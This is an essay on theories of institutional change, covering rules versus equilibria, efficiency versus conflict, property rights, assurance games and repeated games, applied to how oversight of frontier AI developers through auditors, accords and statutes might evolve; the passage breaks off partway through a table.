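# How Oversight Institutions Change: Repair of Failing Rules, Conflict Between Equilibria, and Frontier AI

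## What institutions are and what it means for them to change

Institutional change is the process by which a society's lasting arrangements, such as property law, money, marriage, courts or professional codes, take on a new form. Economists, political scientists and sociologists disagree about its causes. Some hold that people revise rules that have stopped working. Others hold that harmful arrangements can last a long time because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon them, and that they change only when beliefs, incentives or power shift. Both views apply to the oversight of frontier AI, a young and unsettled set of institutions that check the developers of the most capable AI models.

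On 3 December 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met members of the Trump administration's AI task force. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to a White House statement carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. The deadline comes from a September accord, under which a company faces no penalty for failing to hire auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that describes the accord as nonbinding.

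This could be repair, in which the people who worked under a rule fixed a known defect. Developers mostly test their own models, so the company that builds a system is also its main assessor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* presents the outside auditor as an answer to that recurring worry. But it could also be a settlement between parties of unequal strength. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which sounds more like what an industry gets when it wants to avoid a statute. Or the government may have been the stronger party and extracted a promise that the companies would not have made a year earlier. The list of dates fits all three explanations. Choosing among them requires some clarity about what an institution is and, separately, what can cause one to change.

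### Institutions as rules

Most scholars start from a definition by the American economist Douglass North. In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, he called institutions "the rules of the game in a society" and, more formally, "the humanly devised constraints that shape human interaction". His 1990 book repeated the definition and made it standard. The phrase "humanly devised" excludes the laws of physics. North also excluded organisations, such as firms and political parties, because they are players of the game who may try to get the rules rewritten, not rules themselves.

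Formal rules are explicit, like constitutions, statutes and regulations. Informal constraints are norms, conventions and self-imposed codes of conduct. In his Nobel lecture, North listed enforcement alongside both.

Kingston and Caballero (2008), in *Comparing Theories of Institutional Change*, distinguish several things that scholars call "informal". Fishermen may make an agreement that no state enforces, and they can also cancel it by agreement. A person may hold a moral code so firmly that breaking it hurts even when nobody is watching. A convention that nobody designed may last because departing from it does not pay while everyone else keeps to it. Undesigned conventions are hard to fit into a view of institutional change as lawmaking, since there is no meeting at which anybody could propose an amendment.

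For rules that people do make on purpose, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom supplied a useful map. She sorted rules by level:

- Operational rules govern day-to-day dealings.
- Collective-choice rules govern how people make and amend operational rules.
- Constitutional rules govern how people make and amend collective-choice rules.

She also allowed for a "meta-constitutional" level above these, where Kingston and Caballero would put the rules under which the two sides fight a civil war. Rules at higher levels are harder to change, and changing them takes more resources. For example, a company's rule that it tests every model before release would be operational. The board's procedure for amending that rule would be a collective-choice rule, and the charter provisions on how the board's procedures can change would be constitutional.

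People who find a rule unsatisfactory "shift levels", in Ostrom's phrase, and try to change it through the higher-level rules that govern how it can be changed. Each person weighs the costs and benefits they expect from the proposal, and the rule changes only if a "minimum coalition" agrees. The higher-level rules determine who counts towards that coalition, which may be just the dictator in a dictatorship but must be a majority in a democracy. The same dissatisfaction with the same rule can therefore lead to reform in one country but not in another.

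This map does not explain why anyone obeys. Ostrom distinguished rules-in-form, which are written down, from rules-in-use, which people follow. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, object that she could not explain why people follow some rules and not others, because she treated monitoring and enforcement as a cost and did not examine the monitors' incentives. Their example is the Massachusetts highway speed limit of 65 miles an hour. Police sometimes stop a car going 85 but never one going 68. We could suppose that drivers and police follow an unwritten limit of 75, but that would not explain why they behave this way.

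### Institutions as equilibria

The alternative begins with the drivers and the police and asks what each of them gains by acting as they do. It borrows its central concept from game theory, where a "game" is any situation in which each person's result depends on what others do. A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Write s<sub>i</sub>* for player i's strategy, s<sub>−i</sub>* for the strategies of everyone else, and u<sub>i</sub> for i's payoff. Then for every player i and every alternative strategy s<sub>i</sub>:

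u<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>*, s<sub>−i</sub>*) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>−i</sub>*)

The condition concerns departures by one player at a time, so it can hold even if all the players would be much better off moving together to a different outcome.

Greif and Kingston use the example of which side of the road to drive on. Suppose two approaching drivers each get a payoff of 1 if both keep to their right or both keep to their left, and 0 if they choose differently and collide. When both keep right, a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither switches. The same is true when both keep left. The game therefore has more than one equilibrium, and a country's history or legislature determines which one its drivers follow, since nothing about cars or roads does. But a legislature cannot establish just any rule. Greif and Kingston argue that if it ordered women to drive on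 the right and men on the left, the order would not create expectations that gave drivers a reason to follow it, and no such institution would emerge. The law can help drivers coordinate, but each driver chooses a side based on what they expect the others to do.

Kingston and Caballero find elements of this view in the work of the economist Andrew Schotter (1981) and the political scientist Randall Calvert (1995), among others. Calvert held that there is "no separate animal that we can identify as an institution". In his account, people act rationally given what they expect of one another, and "institution" is a label for parts of some of the resulting equilibria. Greif and Kingston think this goes too far, since game theory alone does little to identify which equilibria are institutions. Later theories brought rules back in alongside beliefs.

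The equilibrium account has the advantage of treating enforcers as players like everyone else. A law that makes someone a police officer changes how others interpret the officer's orders and what they expect to happen if they refuse, but not what the officer can physically do. The law works only if the officer, and the judge who backs the officer, have their own reasons to play their parts. An institution is self-enforcing when the participants' own incentives sustain it without an outside enforcer. The rules of war have to be self-enforcing, as Kingston and Caballero point out, because no authority stands above the belligerents.

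In *Why a Theory of Institutions cannot include both Rules and Norms* (2019), the economic historian John Joseph Wallis objects that a rule can be an institution even if people often do not follow it. In many US states, a divorcing couple may write its own settlement within wide limits, and a court applies the standard rules on property and alimony only if one spouse asks. Those rules still matter when neither spouse asks, because both bargain knowing what the court would do if they failed to agree. Wallis concludes that deliberately agreed rules and social norms are different things and need different theories.

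An equilibrium theorist can fairly reply that the spouses are responding to an expectation about another player, the judge. But the example shows that counting how often people comply with a rule can badly understate the rule's effect. The divorce rules affect spouses even outside court because a court is available. An accord with no court behind it will matter only if its parties have some other reason to expect a loss from breaking it.

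Both camps could probably accept a loose definition of an institution as a durable, human-made pattern of rules, expectations and enforcement that shapes how people act. They disagree about when an institution has changed. If institutions are rules, the change happens when people with the authority to amend the text do so, whether or not anyone complies. If they are equilibria, expectations and behaviour have to change, so a new text may change nothing or have effects its drafters never intended. Kingston and Caballero imagine a law that lets police detain travellers at airports. Under the same wording, people might expect the police to use it against terrorists, or to threaten travellers with a missed flight and collect bribes. Behaviour can also change gradually over years without any amendment to the text.

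On the rules account, something changed on 3 December, because the companies had a date for the first time. On the equilibrium account, it was too early to say whether anything had changed. A change would mean that each company expected the others to hire serious auditors and expected to lose something if it alone did not.

### Two senses of efficiency

The claim that people replaced an institution because it was inefficient can rely on either of two definitions of improvement. Under the strict one, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, a change must make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Under the looser one, which economists call Kaldor–Hicks, the winners must gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never actually compensate them.

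Suppose a new audit rule is worth 10 to the public and costs developers 4. The joint gain is 6, so the rule passes the looser test, but it fails the strict one because the developers lose. If the public pays the developers 5, the public still gains 5, the developers gain 1, and the rule passes both tests. Often no such payment takes place. Greif and Kingston, following the economist Daron Acemoglu, attribute this to a commitment problem. The winners can promise compensation before the change, but no outside authority will hold them to it afterwards. A powerful group that foresees this has good reason to block a reform that, with compensation, would have made everyone richer.

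Revising a rule also has costs, such as meetings, lobbying and lawsuits. Change runs by efficiency when a rule has become costly and the joint gain from revising it exceeds the cost of revision. If revision costs 7 in the example, the old rule stays, and keeping it is not a mistake. Change runs by conflict when the balance of power between groups with opposed interests has shifted. The rule then changes because the group that wants the change can now get it, whether the joint gain is 6, zero or negative.

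An equilibrium can be inefficient in both senses. In another version of the road game, two users of a new standard get 2 each, two users of an old one get 1 each, and mismatched users get 0. If everyone is on the old standard, anyone who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1, so nobody switches, although everyone would be better off if all did. Nobody's interests conflict, and no group is blocking the change. Kingston and Caballero observe that an economy can stay stuck this way until a coordinating device, such as legislation or a political entrepreneur, gets people to switch together.

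### Two questions that cross

Pairing the rules account with efficiency and the equilibrium account with conflict has some basis. Greif and Kingston describe the rules account as fundamentally functionalist, because its adherents explain rules by the interests and needs of the people who create them. One large branch of it, Oliver Williamson's transaction-cost economics, assumes that the cheapest workable way of governing a transaction will prevail, roughly because competition eliminates the rest.

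But the pairing doesn't hold in either direction. Gary Libecap, an economist who studied how property rights in fisheries, minerals and public land came about, treats institutions as rules and gives conflict a very large role. Different property rules make different people rich, so groups lobby and bargain over them. A new technology or a change in prices may create a case for reform, but whether reform follows depends on who expects to lose and whether the political rules let them block it. Past agreements make reform harder by creating groups with a stake in the status quo. Ostrom likewise held that powerful groups may stop a beneficial change when the winners cannot commit to compensating them.

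Conversely, equilibria can shift by agreement, as in the game of the two standards, where everyone gains. They can also shift through power. The political scientist Jack Knight argued that when several conventions are possible and each favours different people, those with more bargaining power get the terms they prefer in one transaction after another, until those terms become the convention for everyone.

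So answering one of the two questions does not settle the other. Each cell below pairs a theory with a possible reading of the December audit dates.

| | **Efficiency drives change** | **Conflict drives change** |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutions are rules** | Williamson: cheaper ways of governing a transaction displace dearer ones. *The parties mended a rule under which developers assessed themselves.* | Libecap, Ostrom: groups fight over rules, and likely losers block reform if they can. *The companies accepted auditors in order to keep a binding law away.* |
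| **Institutions are equilibria** | Coordinated shift: people move together to an equilibrium that all prefer. *Each company was willing to pay for audits if its rivals did, and a shared date let them move at once.* | Knight: the stronger side's preferred convention spreads. *Officials gained the means to make refusal costly, and hiring an auditor became each company's best reply.* |

The table sorts explanations, so a scholar can appear in more than one cell. Ostrom is best known for finding that many communities devise rules that protect a shared fishery or forest, which appears to fit an efficiency explanation. She found this more often in groups with few decision-makers, long time horizons and similar interests, and people with similar interests have less to fight about. The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. If the companies hire auditors and then ignore them, that is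 evidence against the claim that an equilibrium has moved, but it does not show whether the promise began as a repair or as a concession.

### The layers of frontier AI oversight

Four kinds of institution make up frontier AI oversight. Companies write safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Governments test models. Under a US executive order described in Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), developers may submit their most powerful systems up to 30 days before release. Legislatures pass statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act, which sets binding rules for high-risk systems. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) contrasted these rules with the American approach. Companies also sign voluntary accords, such as the one of September 2026. Duball's *White House,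 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* took that accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The minimum coalition needed for change differs among these institutions. A company can rewrite its own framework alone, a statute needs a legislature, and a single signatory can leave an accord.

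## Why rules might change when they stop working

In the efficiency mechanism, a change in prices, technology or knowledge makes an old rule more costly. Someone notices that a different rule would leave people better off and proposes it. The people affected bargain over the terms, and they revise the rule if the gains cover both the losses and the cost of reaching agreement. Each person only has to see a gain for themselves and be able to strike a deal with the others; nobody has to care about society as a whole.

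### Hunting grounds around Quebec

In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz (1967) made the classic case that new property rights emerge when the gains from internalising externalities exceed the costs. Externalities are effects on other people that a person ignores because making them count in the decision would cost too much. A hunter who takes a beaver, for example, leaves fewer for everyone else. A change in ownership can internalise such an effect, so that whoever causes the harm also bears it. People may therefore lack a property right for a good reason, since policing it could cost more than the harm it would prevent.

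His main evidence came from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's study of the Montagnais, an indigenous people around Quebec. In Jesuit accounts from 1633–34 and 1647–48, Leacock found no sign of private hunting land. The Montagnais then hunted mainly for food and for the few furs their families needed, so overhunting did too little harm to be worth preventing. The fur trade made furs far more valuable, and hunting increased. By the early eighteenth century, groups in the region were dividing the land into plots about two leagues square, at first only temporarily. An account from 1723 describes hunters marking trees with their crests to avoid encroaching on one another. By the middle of the century, the territories were fairly stable. A starving hunter could still kill and eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail, so the rule protected what the traders paid for.

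Demsetz also compared regions. Private hunting land did not develop on the southwestern plains, where no animal was as valuable as the beaver and grazing animals wandered too widely for a boundary to keep them in. In the Northwest, where forest animals predominated and ships came to trade for furs, families held hunting land and could pass it to their heirs. This comparison is more persuasive than the timing in Quebec alone, because both the benefits of ownership and the difficulty of keeping animals on owned land varied.

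But Demsetz's account explains only when a new rule would be worth adopting, not how people get from the old rule to the new one. Nobody in the story proposes or negotiates a rule. Demsetz acknowledged that a rigorous test would need much more empirical work, and he declined to say whether people adjust property rights consciously. He thought rights in Western societies had mostly changed through gradual shifts in custom and court precedent, a process he called partly "hit-and-miss". According to *Pursuing a Grand Theory* (Telles, 2024), the economist Thráinn Eggertsson later classed such work as a "naive theory of property rights" because it explained exclusive rights without modelling the social and political institutions through which people create those rights.

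### What sets off a revision

*An Economic Theory of Institutional Change* (Lin 1989) lists four kinds of change that can stop an existing arrangement from being the most efficient one available.

- People may gain new options. They can learn from social science, copy another society, or take advantage of a government's decision to lift a ban. China had prohibited household farming in favour of collectives, and after the policy shifted, about 95 percent of rural households switched between 1980 and 1983.
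- Technology may alter the cost of a rule. Cheap barbed wire made it practical to fence grazing land in the American West, which people had until then used in common.
- Relative prices may shift over the long run. When food prices rose in England, enclosing open fields became profitable, and Lin cites an estimate that it returned about 17 percent a year despite the cost of fencing.
- A neighbouring institution may change. Once Chinese households farmed for themselves, markets for rural labour, land and credit reappeared.

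These causes explain why someone might want a new rule. Davis and North, in *Institutional Change and American Economic Growth*, tried to work out who would act and what they would choose. They published the theory as an article in 1970 and as a book in 1971. As Telles describes it, they took the basic political and legal rules as given and supposed that some outside shock creates income that nobody can capture under existing arrangements. A group notices the opportunity. It can then act through individuals, through voluntary cooperation or through government, and it picks whichever arrangement promises the most after costs. In standard present-value notation, the group compares for each arrangement j

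V<sub>j</sub> = −K<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>t</sub> (B<sub>jt</sub> − C<sub>jt</sub>) / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>

where K<sub>j</sub> is the cost of setting the arrangement up, B<sub>jt</sub> and C<sub>jt</sub> are its benefits and running costs in year t, and r is the rate at which the group discounts the future. It acts if the best available V<sub>j</sub> is higher than what it gets from leaving things alone. The new arrangement arrives with a lag, because organising takes time.

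Davis and North used this to explain why Americans adopted the business corporation, whose limited liability and unlimited life made it easier to raise capital for large enterprises. They also used it to explain why governments invested in canals in the 1830s, when private capital markets were too undeveloped to fund them. The approach has the advantage of treating private and public solutions as alternatives that people choose between based on cost.

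Lin distinguishes induced change from imposed change. Individuals or groups introduce induced change voluntarily, in response to an opportunity for profit, while governments introduce imposed change by order or law. People have to expect a gain before they will agree to a change, but a government can impose a rule purely to move income from one group to another.

Even voluntary change can be hard to classify. In some Philippine villages, anyone could traditionally help harvest the rice and keep one-sixth of what they gathered. After high-yield rice arrived and labour became more plentiful, landowners moved to a contract that kept the same share but let only workers who had weeded the fields without pay join the harvest. Lin presents this as induced change and notes that it lowered the real wage. He suggests that villagers accepted it because it still looked like the sharing they were used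 to, whereas they might have rejected an open labour market. The new contract may well have been more efficient, but some of the landowners' gain seems to have come from the workers' lower wages.

### Bargaining over an audit rule

The economist Ronald Coase gave the standard analysis of bargaining in 1960. As Demsetz restates it, if transactions cost nothing and people can trade their rights, they will use resources efficiently whoever holds the rights at the start. (The result is slightly more complicated if the distribution of wealth affects what people want.) Demsetz's example is military service. Under one system, taxpayers have to pay people enough to volunteer, and under the other, draftees can pay taxpayers to be let off. The same people serve under both systems, because those who would pay the most to get out are also those who would ask the most to volunteer.

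In practice, transactions have costs. Suppose a new rule would require outside audits of AI models. A government agency values the audits at 10, a cloud company that resells the models values them at 5, and the developer would lose 6 in fees and delays. The joint gain is 10 + 5 − 6 = 9. Negotiating the rule costs 4, which leaves a gain of 5.

The winners can share this in many ways. For example, the agency could put in 7 and the cloud company 3, which would cover 6 for the developer and 4 for the negotiations. The agency then gains 3 overall, the cloud company gains 2, and the developer loses nothing. If the developer insists on 7, the winners still keep 4. On the efficiency account, the rule therefore changes, and it would still change at any negotiating cost below 9. But the developer has to believe that the winners will pay once the rule is in force.

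In this example, the deal can also fail even though everyone could gain from it. If the cloud company contributes nothing, the agency has to pay the full 10 and ends up with zero. The agency then has no reason to go ahead, although the cloud company would benefit if it did. Lin argues that this kind of free riding is inherent in changes to formal rules, because everyone under a new rule benefits whether or not they helped bring it about. Other groups can also copy the rule without paying to design it. Voluntary action will therefore produce fewer new institutions than would be best for society.

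Lin gives two possible remedies. A political entrepreneur, someone who organises others to change a rule, may find a division of the gains that everybody can accept. Their own reward may be prestige or political support rather than money. The state can also impose the rule, but whoever runs the state will do this only if it benefits them, and they may lack the information to choose well.

Imposing a rule also removes the safeguard that consent provides. Suppose the developer stands to lose 14 instead of 6. The joint gain falls to 1, so after negotiating costs of 4 the three parties together are 3 worse off, and they would never agree to the rule voluntarily. But if the agency and the cloud company can outvote the developer, they still gain 11 after paying for the negotiations, so they have reason to impose it.

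Existing rules also affect how hard it is to bargain over new ones. Demsetz imagines a farmer who offers to pay an engineer to stop building a dam on communal land. The engineer can agree to stop but cannot prevent another engineer from starting, so the farmer has to bargain with the whole community. If the land were private, the farmer and the engineer could settle the matter between themselves. The rules that most need replacing may therefore be the hardest to replace through bargaining.

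### Selection by competition

Rules could also improve without anyone bargaining over them or even understanding why they work. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, developed this idea for business firms. He argued that because firms cannot foresee the results of their decisions, it makes little sense to say that they choose the action that maximises profit. But only firms that make profits survive, whatever their owners were thinking.

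If thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has petrol stations, soon only the travellers on that road will still be moving. They were lucky, though an observer might think they had planned well. If the petrol moves to a different road, the pattern of travel will change even though no traveller changes route. In the same way, Alchian suggests, if wages rise and no employer responds, the firms that happened to use less labour will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving. The average firm will then use less labour, as if employers had planned it.

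Alchian adds that firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and sometimes innovate by copying badly. Rules of thumb about pricing or accounting can spread this way even if nobody knows whether they contributed to the success.

This means the efficiency account can hold even if people have limited knowledge. But selection picks the best of what people have tried, which may be far from the best available. Alchian compares trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can climb to the top of its own rock, but it might first have to go down to reach the top of the mound. And if conditions keep changing, people cannot compare the results of different attempts.

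Survival is also weak evidence of quality. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the two players are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. An institution's long life may also be partly luck, and we would need to know how many similar institutions failed before drawing conclusions from its survival.

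The approach works best where there are many competitors. Kingston and Caballero find it plausible for the contracts that firms use in a competitive industry, but implausible for something like the US Constitution. Friedrich Hayek extended selection to whole societies, arguing that groups with better rules displace others. Kingston and Caballero reply that the common law, which Hayek admired, never replaced civil law on the continent, even though England prospered under it for centuries. Experimenters have since tested competition between institutions on a much smaller scale.

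A further problem arises when the benefit of a rule goes to outsiders, because competition rewards what is profitable for the firm. If customers cannot tell whether an AI developer's audits are any good, a developer that buys cheap ones will save money and may do better than its rivals. Selection would then spread cheap audits, even if the public would gain far more from serious ones than they cost.

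### When a costly rule counts as inefficient

Oliver Williamson proposed a test he called remediableness. An arrangement counts as inefficient only if someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place with an expected net gain. Showing that the arrangement has costs, or that an ideal one would do better, is not enough.

In the original audit example, the old rule fails this test because the parties could replace it and still gain 5. If negotiating cost 10, the old rule would pass. The test seems right, at least in counting this cost, because reformers often compare an actual institution with one that exists only on paper and leave out the cost of moving from one to the other.

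But almost any obstacle can be counted as a cost of change. Suppose the developer hires lobbyists who drag out the negotiations until they cost 10 instead of 4. The old rule now counts as efficient, although it survives only because the developer fought to keep it. If we treat all such resistance as a cost, every existing rule counts as efficient.

Telles finds a similar problem in Davis and North's model, which can make every new arrangement look like the best outcome for society. He quotes the economists Brian Binger and Elizabeth Hoffman, who complain that this reasoning is circular when applied to the past. Nobody in the Middle Ages recorded their transaction costs, so historians have to infer them. A historian who infers them from the arrangement itself will always conclude that it was efficient. The claim is testable only if we estimate the costs independently, preferably before the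 change, and allow for the possibility that a rule worth replacing stayed in place.

### Usefulness needs a mechanism

The philosopher Jon Elster raised a more basic objection to functional explanation across the social sciences, which explains something by its beneficial effects. A rule's effects come after the rule, so they cannot have caused it in any ordinary way. For example, a legislature might require audits as a favour to accounting firms, and the audits might then reassure investors. That benefit would not explain why the law passed. To use it to explain why the law survives, we would have to show that it feeds back to keep the law in place, for instance because investors lobby against repeal. Elster complained that social scientists often identify a benefit and assume this feedback without demonstrating it.

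*Institutions and (In)efficiency* (2022), a chapter in the book *Theories of Institutions*, finds that efficiency accounts of where institutions come from can commit the fallacy of *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, or treating whatever came earlier as the cause. The chapter finds these accounts better at explaining why institutions last or change.

Defenders can reply that bargaining and selection are the links Elster asks for. When people bargain, they create the rule because they expect its benefit. Under competitive selection, the benefit helps those who follow the rule survive and leads others to copy them, so the rule spreads.

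I think the reply is sound in principle, but it only helps if one of these processes took place. If the explanation is bargaining, we should look for people who foresaw the gain, made proposals and perhaps compensated the losers. If it is selection, we should look for a range of competing rules, a reason why some did better, and enough time for the others to disappear. In his fur trade case, Demsetz shows no negotiations, nor does he show that groups without hunting territories failed or copied those that had them. The correlation between the territories and the fur trade is still striking, and it would be odd if the value of furs played no part, but we can't tell from the correlation which process was at work.

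### How North changed his mind

Douglass North became interested in institutions partly through the history of shipping. In a 1968 study, he found that ocean shipping became much more productive between 1600 and 1850 without any technological breakthrough that could explain it. The Dutch *fluyt*, a cheap cargo ship with a small crew, already existed, but on many routes the threat of pirates forced shipowners to carry guns and extra men. As piracy declined, they could use ships like the *fluyt* more widely, so better security produced the kind of productivity gain that economists usually credited to better machines.

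Douglass North took the efficiency view much further in the early 1970s. *The Rise of the Western World* (1973), which he wrote with Robert Paul Thomas, treated serfdom as a kind of contract in which peasants exchanged labour for their lords' protection. The plague killed at least a third of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. Labour became scarce, so lords had to offer better terms, and serfdom in Western Europe eventually ended.

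Critics disputed that serfdom was a voluntary exchange, and the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued that North and Thomas had misjudged the alternatives. Their account also does not easily explain Eastern Europe, where Telles notes that serfdom returned although labour had become scarcer in the same way. Scarce labour makes workers more valuable, which gives lords reason both to compete for them and to tie them down, so we cannot predict from prices alone which they will do.

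By the early 1980s North had abandoned the efficiency view. *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981) models a ruler who designs property rights to maximise tax revenue. The rules that do this may be quite different from those that would maximise the country's income. Suppose a country produces 100 under a royal trading monopoly, from which the ruler collects 30. Free trade would raise output to 120, but the ruler could collect only 24 from so many scattered merchants. The ruler therefore keeps the monopoly, and the country goes without the extra 20. In principle the merchants could make up the ruler's loss of 6 and still be better off, if they could organise themselves and trust the ruler to keep the bargain. Kingston and Caballero note that such a ruler cannot ignore efficiency completely, because the ruler's main constraint is the threat from rivals.

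North's 1990 book, *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, extended the argument to organisations. Organisations form to take advantage of the opportunities that existing rules create, and they acquire the skills those rules reward. If the rules reward restricting trade, people will get better at it and use what they earn to defend the rules. North still thought that changes in relative prices lead people to renegotiate, but he no longer expected the result to be efficient, because formal rules generally favour those with enough bargaining power to write them.

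## Why costly arrangements persist and how they break down

A costly rule can survive because somebody powerful profits from it, as North's ruler does from the royal monopoly. It can also survive even if everyone wants to be rid of it, as when nobody will abandon an old technical standard alone. An assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if confident that the others will, models how confident people must be in one another before they can abandon such a rule.

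### An assurance game between two developers

Two AI developers, A and B, each choose strict or lax safety rules without knowing the other's choice. If both are strict, customers trust the technology and each developer earns 4. If both are lax, each earns 2. If only one is strict, it pays for precautions, loses business to its rival and earns 0, while the rival earns 3. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

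| | **B strict** | **B lax** |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A lax** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

There are two equilibria, one in which both developers have strict rules and one in which both have lax rules. When both are strict, a developer that relaxes its rules alone lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. When both are lax, a developer that tightens its rules alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. Both developers prefer the strict equilibrium.

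A's best choice depends on what it expects of B. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will be strict. Strict rules then earn A an average of 4p. Lax rules earn it 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Strict rules are at least as good when

4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will be strict, A still does better by being lax, averaging 2.6 rather than 2.4. Strictness is riskier because a strict developer that misjudges its rival gets nothing, while a lax one always gets at least 2. B is in the same position, and it also has to consider that A may doubt B will be strict. So both may end up lax even though each would prefer that both be strict.

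Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 1 on lax developers. Lax rules then earn 1 + p on average, and the threshold falls to 1/3. For a penalty of f, the threshold is (2 − f)/3. With a penalty of 1, it is still an equilibrium for both developers to be lax, since a lax developer facing a lax rival keeps 1 and would get 0 by switching. If each is sure that the other will stay lax, both will pay the penalty and stay lax. But each now needs much less confidence that the other will switch to make switching worthwhile.

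If the penalty is above 2, strict rules are a developer's best choice whatever the other developer does. It no longer has to predict what its rival will do, but it still has to judge whether the regulator will enforce the penalty. A penalty of 4 that a developer expects to pay a quarter of the time has the same average effect as a certain penalty of 1. If a penalty works perfectly, nobody pays it, so we can't tell from an absence of fines whether developers fear the regulator or ignore it.

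Developers could also escape without any penalty if something, such as a shared deadline, raised each one's confidence in the other above 2/3 at the same time.

### When confidence is not enough

In a prisoner's dilemma, greater confidence that a rival will be strict does not give a developer a reason to be strict. Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn 3 if both are strict and 1 if both are lax. If only one is strict, it earns 0 and the lax one earns 5, perhaps because the lax one captures most of the market. A then earns more by being lax whether B is strict (5 against 3) or lax (1 against 0), so A does better by being lax however likely B is to be strict. A's gain from being lax rises from 1 if it is certain B will be lax to 2 if it is certain B will be strict.

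The two games can look the same from outside, because in both we would see two lax developers who truthfully say they wish everyone were strict. In the assurance game, a believable promise may be enough to change their behaviour. But in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, neither developer has a reason to keep its promise, so either the payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty above 2, or the developers have to expect to meet again.

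In the first table, the key question is whether a developer that is lax alone earns more or less than the 4 it would get if both were strict. People disagree about the answer for the AI race.

### Can an equilibrium change from within?

Both models explain why arrangements persist, but they make it hard to see how an arrangement could change from within. If nobody gains by acting differently, only an outside shock, such as a war or an invention, seems able to end it. The political scientists Peter Hall and Rosemary Taylor raised this problem in 1996. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, accept it as a basically fair criticism of earlier game-theoretic work, in which change from within appears to be a contradiction in terms.

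Outside shocks don't fully solve the problem either. According to a family of results known as the folk theorem, many different patterns of behaviour can be equilibria when patient people deal with each other repeatedly. Greif and Laitin note the corollary that any one pattern can usually remain an equilibrium over a wide range of conditions. When conditions change, the old behaviour may therefore still be available along with the new. The penalty of 1 was such a shock, and the both-lax equilibrium survived it.

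They give several reasons why people tend to keep to the old behaviour. People know little about each other's payoffs, patience and alternatives, and couldn't work out the best strategy from scratch even if they knew more. A familiar rule lets them know roughly what to expect. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who know only their own payoffs and patience can learn to predict one another and settle into an equilibrium, as long as their initial beliefs give some probability to what the others will actually do. A shared rule gives people such beliefs. Once they have settled, as long as everyone else behaves as before, anyone who can't observe the underlying conditions will reasonably assume that nothing has changed.

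People also have limited attention. Rules are useful partly because people can follow them without thinking, so they may miss a change that would have been easy to notice. Those who do notice may gain by keeping quiet. Even if everyone notices, there may be several new ways to behave, and the old way is the only one everybody expects.

### Conditions that the institution itself changes

This inertia allows an institution to change from within. Game theorists normally distinguish parameters, which they take as given, from variables, which they try to explain. Greif and Laitin add quasi-parameters, conditions that look fixed in the short run but that the institution slowly alters. Examples include people's wealth, their sense of identity and the relative strength of different groups. We can treat these conditions as fixed when we study whether people will follow an institution today, but we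 have to account for how they change when we study whether people will still follow it in fifty years.

An institution is self-reinforcing if these slow changes widen the range of circumstances in which people do best by following it, and self-undermining if they narrow that range. The two may look identical for a long time because people behave the same way in both. The difference becomes visible when a shock arrives that only the self-reinforcing institution can withstand. If the undermining never stops, a self-undermining institution will eventually fail even without a shock.

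An institution can reinforce itself even as its members benefit less from it. Greif and Laitin use public pensions as an example. With a secure pension, people may live longer and have fewer children, since they no longer depend on their children in old age. Each worker then has more pensioners to support, so the scheme becomes a worse deal. But there are also more elderly voters, so political support for the scheme grows.

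When people understand that an institution is being undermined, they may deliberately design a replacement. Otherwise, change has to wait for someone who is willing to take a risk or who knows more than the rest. Greif and Laitin therefore expect many institutional changes to look abrupt, often coming with a crisis, after a long period in which only the underlying conditions were changing.

### How temptation can build up unnoticed

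The two developers in the prisoner's dilemma can illustrate this if they play it every year with no known end. Each developer's strategy is to stay strict as long as both have always been strict, and to be lax forever after any lapse.

Let R be the yearly payoff when both are strict, P the payoff when both are lax, and T the temptation, which is what a developer earns in the year it lapses alone. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. It is lower for an impatient developer, or for one that may not be in business next year. Staying strict is worth

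R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

and lapsing is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Staying strict is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the developers need a discount factor of at least 0.5. Theirs is 0.7, so they cooperate. Now suppose that cooperation itself raises the temptation. For example, years of good behaviour might build public trust in AI, which enlarges the market that a developer could grab by cutting corners. R, P and δ stay the same. (The payoff from being strict alone does not appear in the condition, and we can suppose that it falls as T rises.)

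| **Temptation T** | **Discount factor needed** | **Value of staying strict** | **Value of lapsing** | **Behaviour** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 10 | 7.33 | strict |
| 6 | 0.60 | 10 | 8.33 | strict |
| 7 | 0.67 | 10 | 9.33 | strict |
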